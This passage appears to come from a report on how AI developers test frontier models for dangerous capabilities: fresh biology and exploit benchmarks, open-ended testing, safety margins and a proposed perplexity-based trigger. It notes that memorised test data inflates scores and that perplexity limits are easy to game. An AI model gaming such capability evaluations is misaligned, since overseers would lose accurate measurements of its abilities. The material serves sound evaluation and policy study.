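The most direct way to keep a model from recalling answers is to test it on new tasks. Besides rebuilding ExploitBench, OpenAI has introduced three biology tests that use unpublished laboratory results. In one, a model is given data on how about half of 411 small changes to a human protein affect its function, and has to predict the effects of the rest. OpenAI put the well-studied changes in the data it gave the model, so that published papers would not reveal the answers. Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, below the provisional threshold of 0.60.

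OpenAI argues that a low score on this test may indicate limited ability at the harder task of designing something new. The safety case proposed by Goemans and colleagues relies on the same reasoning. Both arguments are weaker because AI capabilities are uneven, so a model may fail an easier task and still succeed at a harder one. OpenAI set the threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to revise it.

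Fresh tests are usually small. OpenAI's new version of ExploitBench has only 20 flaws, so a model that exploited all of them could still have a true success rate as low as 86% on similar flaws, and a model that exploited none could have a rate as high as 14% (one-sided 95% limits). The tasks also stop being fresh as later models train on reports of the same flaws, and, like the old tests, they leave out unlisted routes.

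### Open-ended testing and the EU code

Open-ended testing addresses unlisted routes more directly. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes how developers can comply with the safety rules in the AI Act. METR based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the code's safety chapter, though it warns that the example may not fully comply. A developer that adopted the example would commit to "open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviors and properties", safety margins, and strong efforts to bring out a model's abilities.

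OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests are examples of this approach. They can show convincingly that a model has a capability, because a working attack doesn't need to be compared with a list of known examples. They are much worse at showing that a model lacks one. If Astra had found nothing after 41 hours, OpenAI would not have known whether another hour, a different browser or a better set of tools would have changed the result.

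The choice of targets also depends on what evaluators already worry about. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how developers often choose threat scenarios by starting from the worst outcomes. One method it suggests is to study past catastrophic attacks, such as the Morris Worm of 1988 and NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017. A test designed this way may miss a new kind of harm, even though it can reveal new ways to carry out an attack.

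In biology, testers cannot build a weapon to check its design, so they have to rely on expert ratings or harmless substitutes, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

### Safety margins

With a safety margin, a developer acts before a model appears to reach the threshold. METR's example framework includes a cyber tier for models that can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For a twofold margin, a developer could apply that tier's safeguards once a model can solve half of the four-hour challenges. The margin would help if attackers later got more from the model than the evaluators had, or if the model improved between tests.

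The size of the margin is hard to justify. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. The buffer was meant to let the company detect danger well before a model reached the threshold. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish such a buffer and could not confidently predict one with its methods. It replaced the fixed number with informal estimates in October 2024.

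Some known measurement errors are larger than any plausible margin. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon differed more than twentyfold depending on how shortcuts were counted. A twofold margin would do little to correct an error of that size. Margins also protect only against scores that are too low. If recall has inflated the scores, a margin adds more false alarms.

A safety margin helps with unlisted routes to harm only if a model's skill on the listed tasks rises along with its skill on the missing ones. GPT-6.2 improved at protein design while its biological risk scores slipped, which suggests the two may not rise together.

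### Triggers that need no list of hazards

A developer could instead respond to a model's general capability, without trying to predict what harm it might do. METR's example framework uses this approach to decide when to test, with lighter evaluations each time effective compute doubles. A more ambitious version would use general capability to decide when a developer needs stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something close to this on 30 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to revise them over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

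Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, before seeing it. If the probabilities of the N pieces that actually came next were p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model assigns three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

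Perplexity is attractive for the problem of unlisted routes because testers can measure it on any new text, without writing questions about weapons or guessing which attacks a model might invent. It also changes smoothly, so it doesn't depend on whether a model just passes or just fails a small set of hard tasks. But testers would still have to keep the text out of training. A model that has memorized a passage predicts it very well, so contamination would make perplexity misleading too.

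Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions. This training can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text.

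GPT-4 Turbo's improvement on buffer overflows supports Kaplan's first objection. The improvement came from better scaffolding and repeated attempts. The model stayed the same, and so did its perplexity, so a limit based on perplexity would have missed all of the improvement.

General triggers can also cause false alarms. If a developer filters hazardous biology out of the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, the model might predict ordinary text about as well as before while knowing much less about weapons. A perplexity limit would treat the filtered and unfiltered models alike. It also doesn't show whether a model needs safeguards against misuse in biology, hacking or both, so a developer would still need tests of particular dangers.
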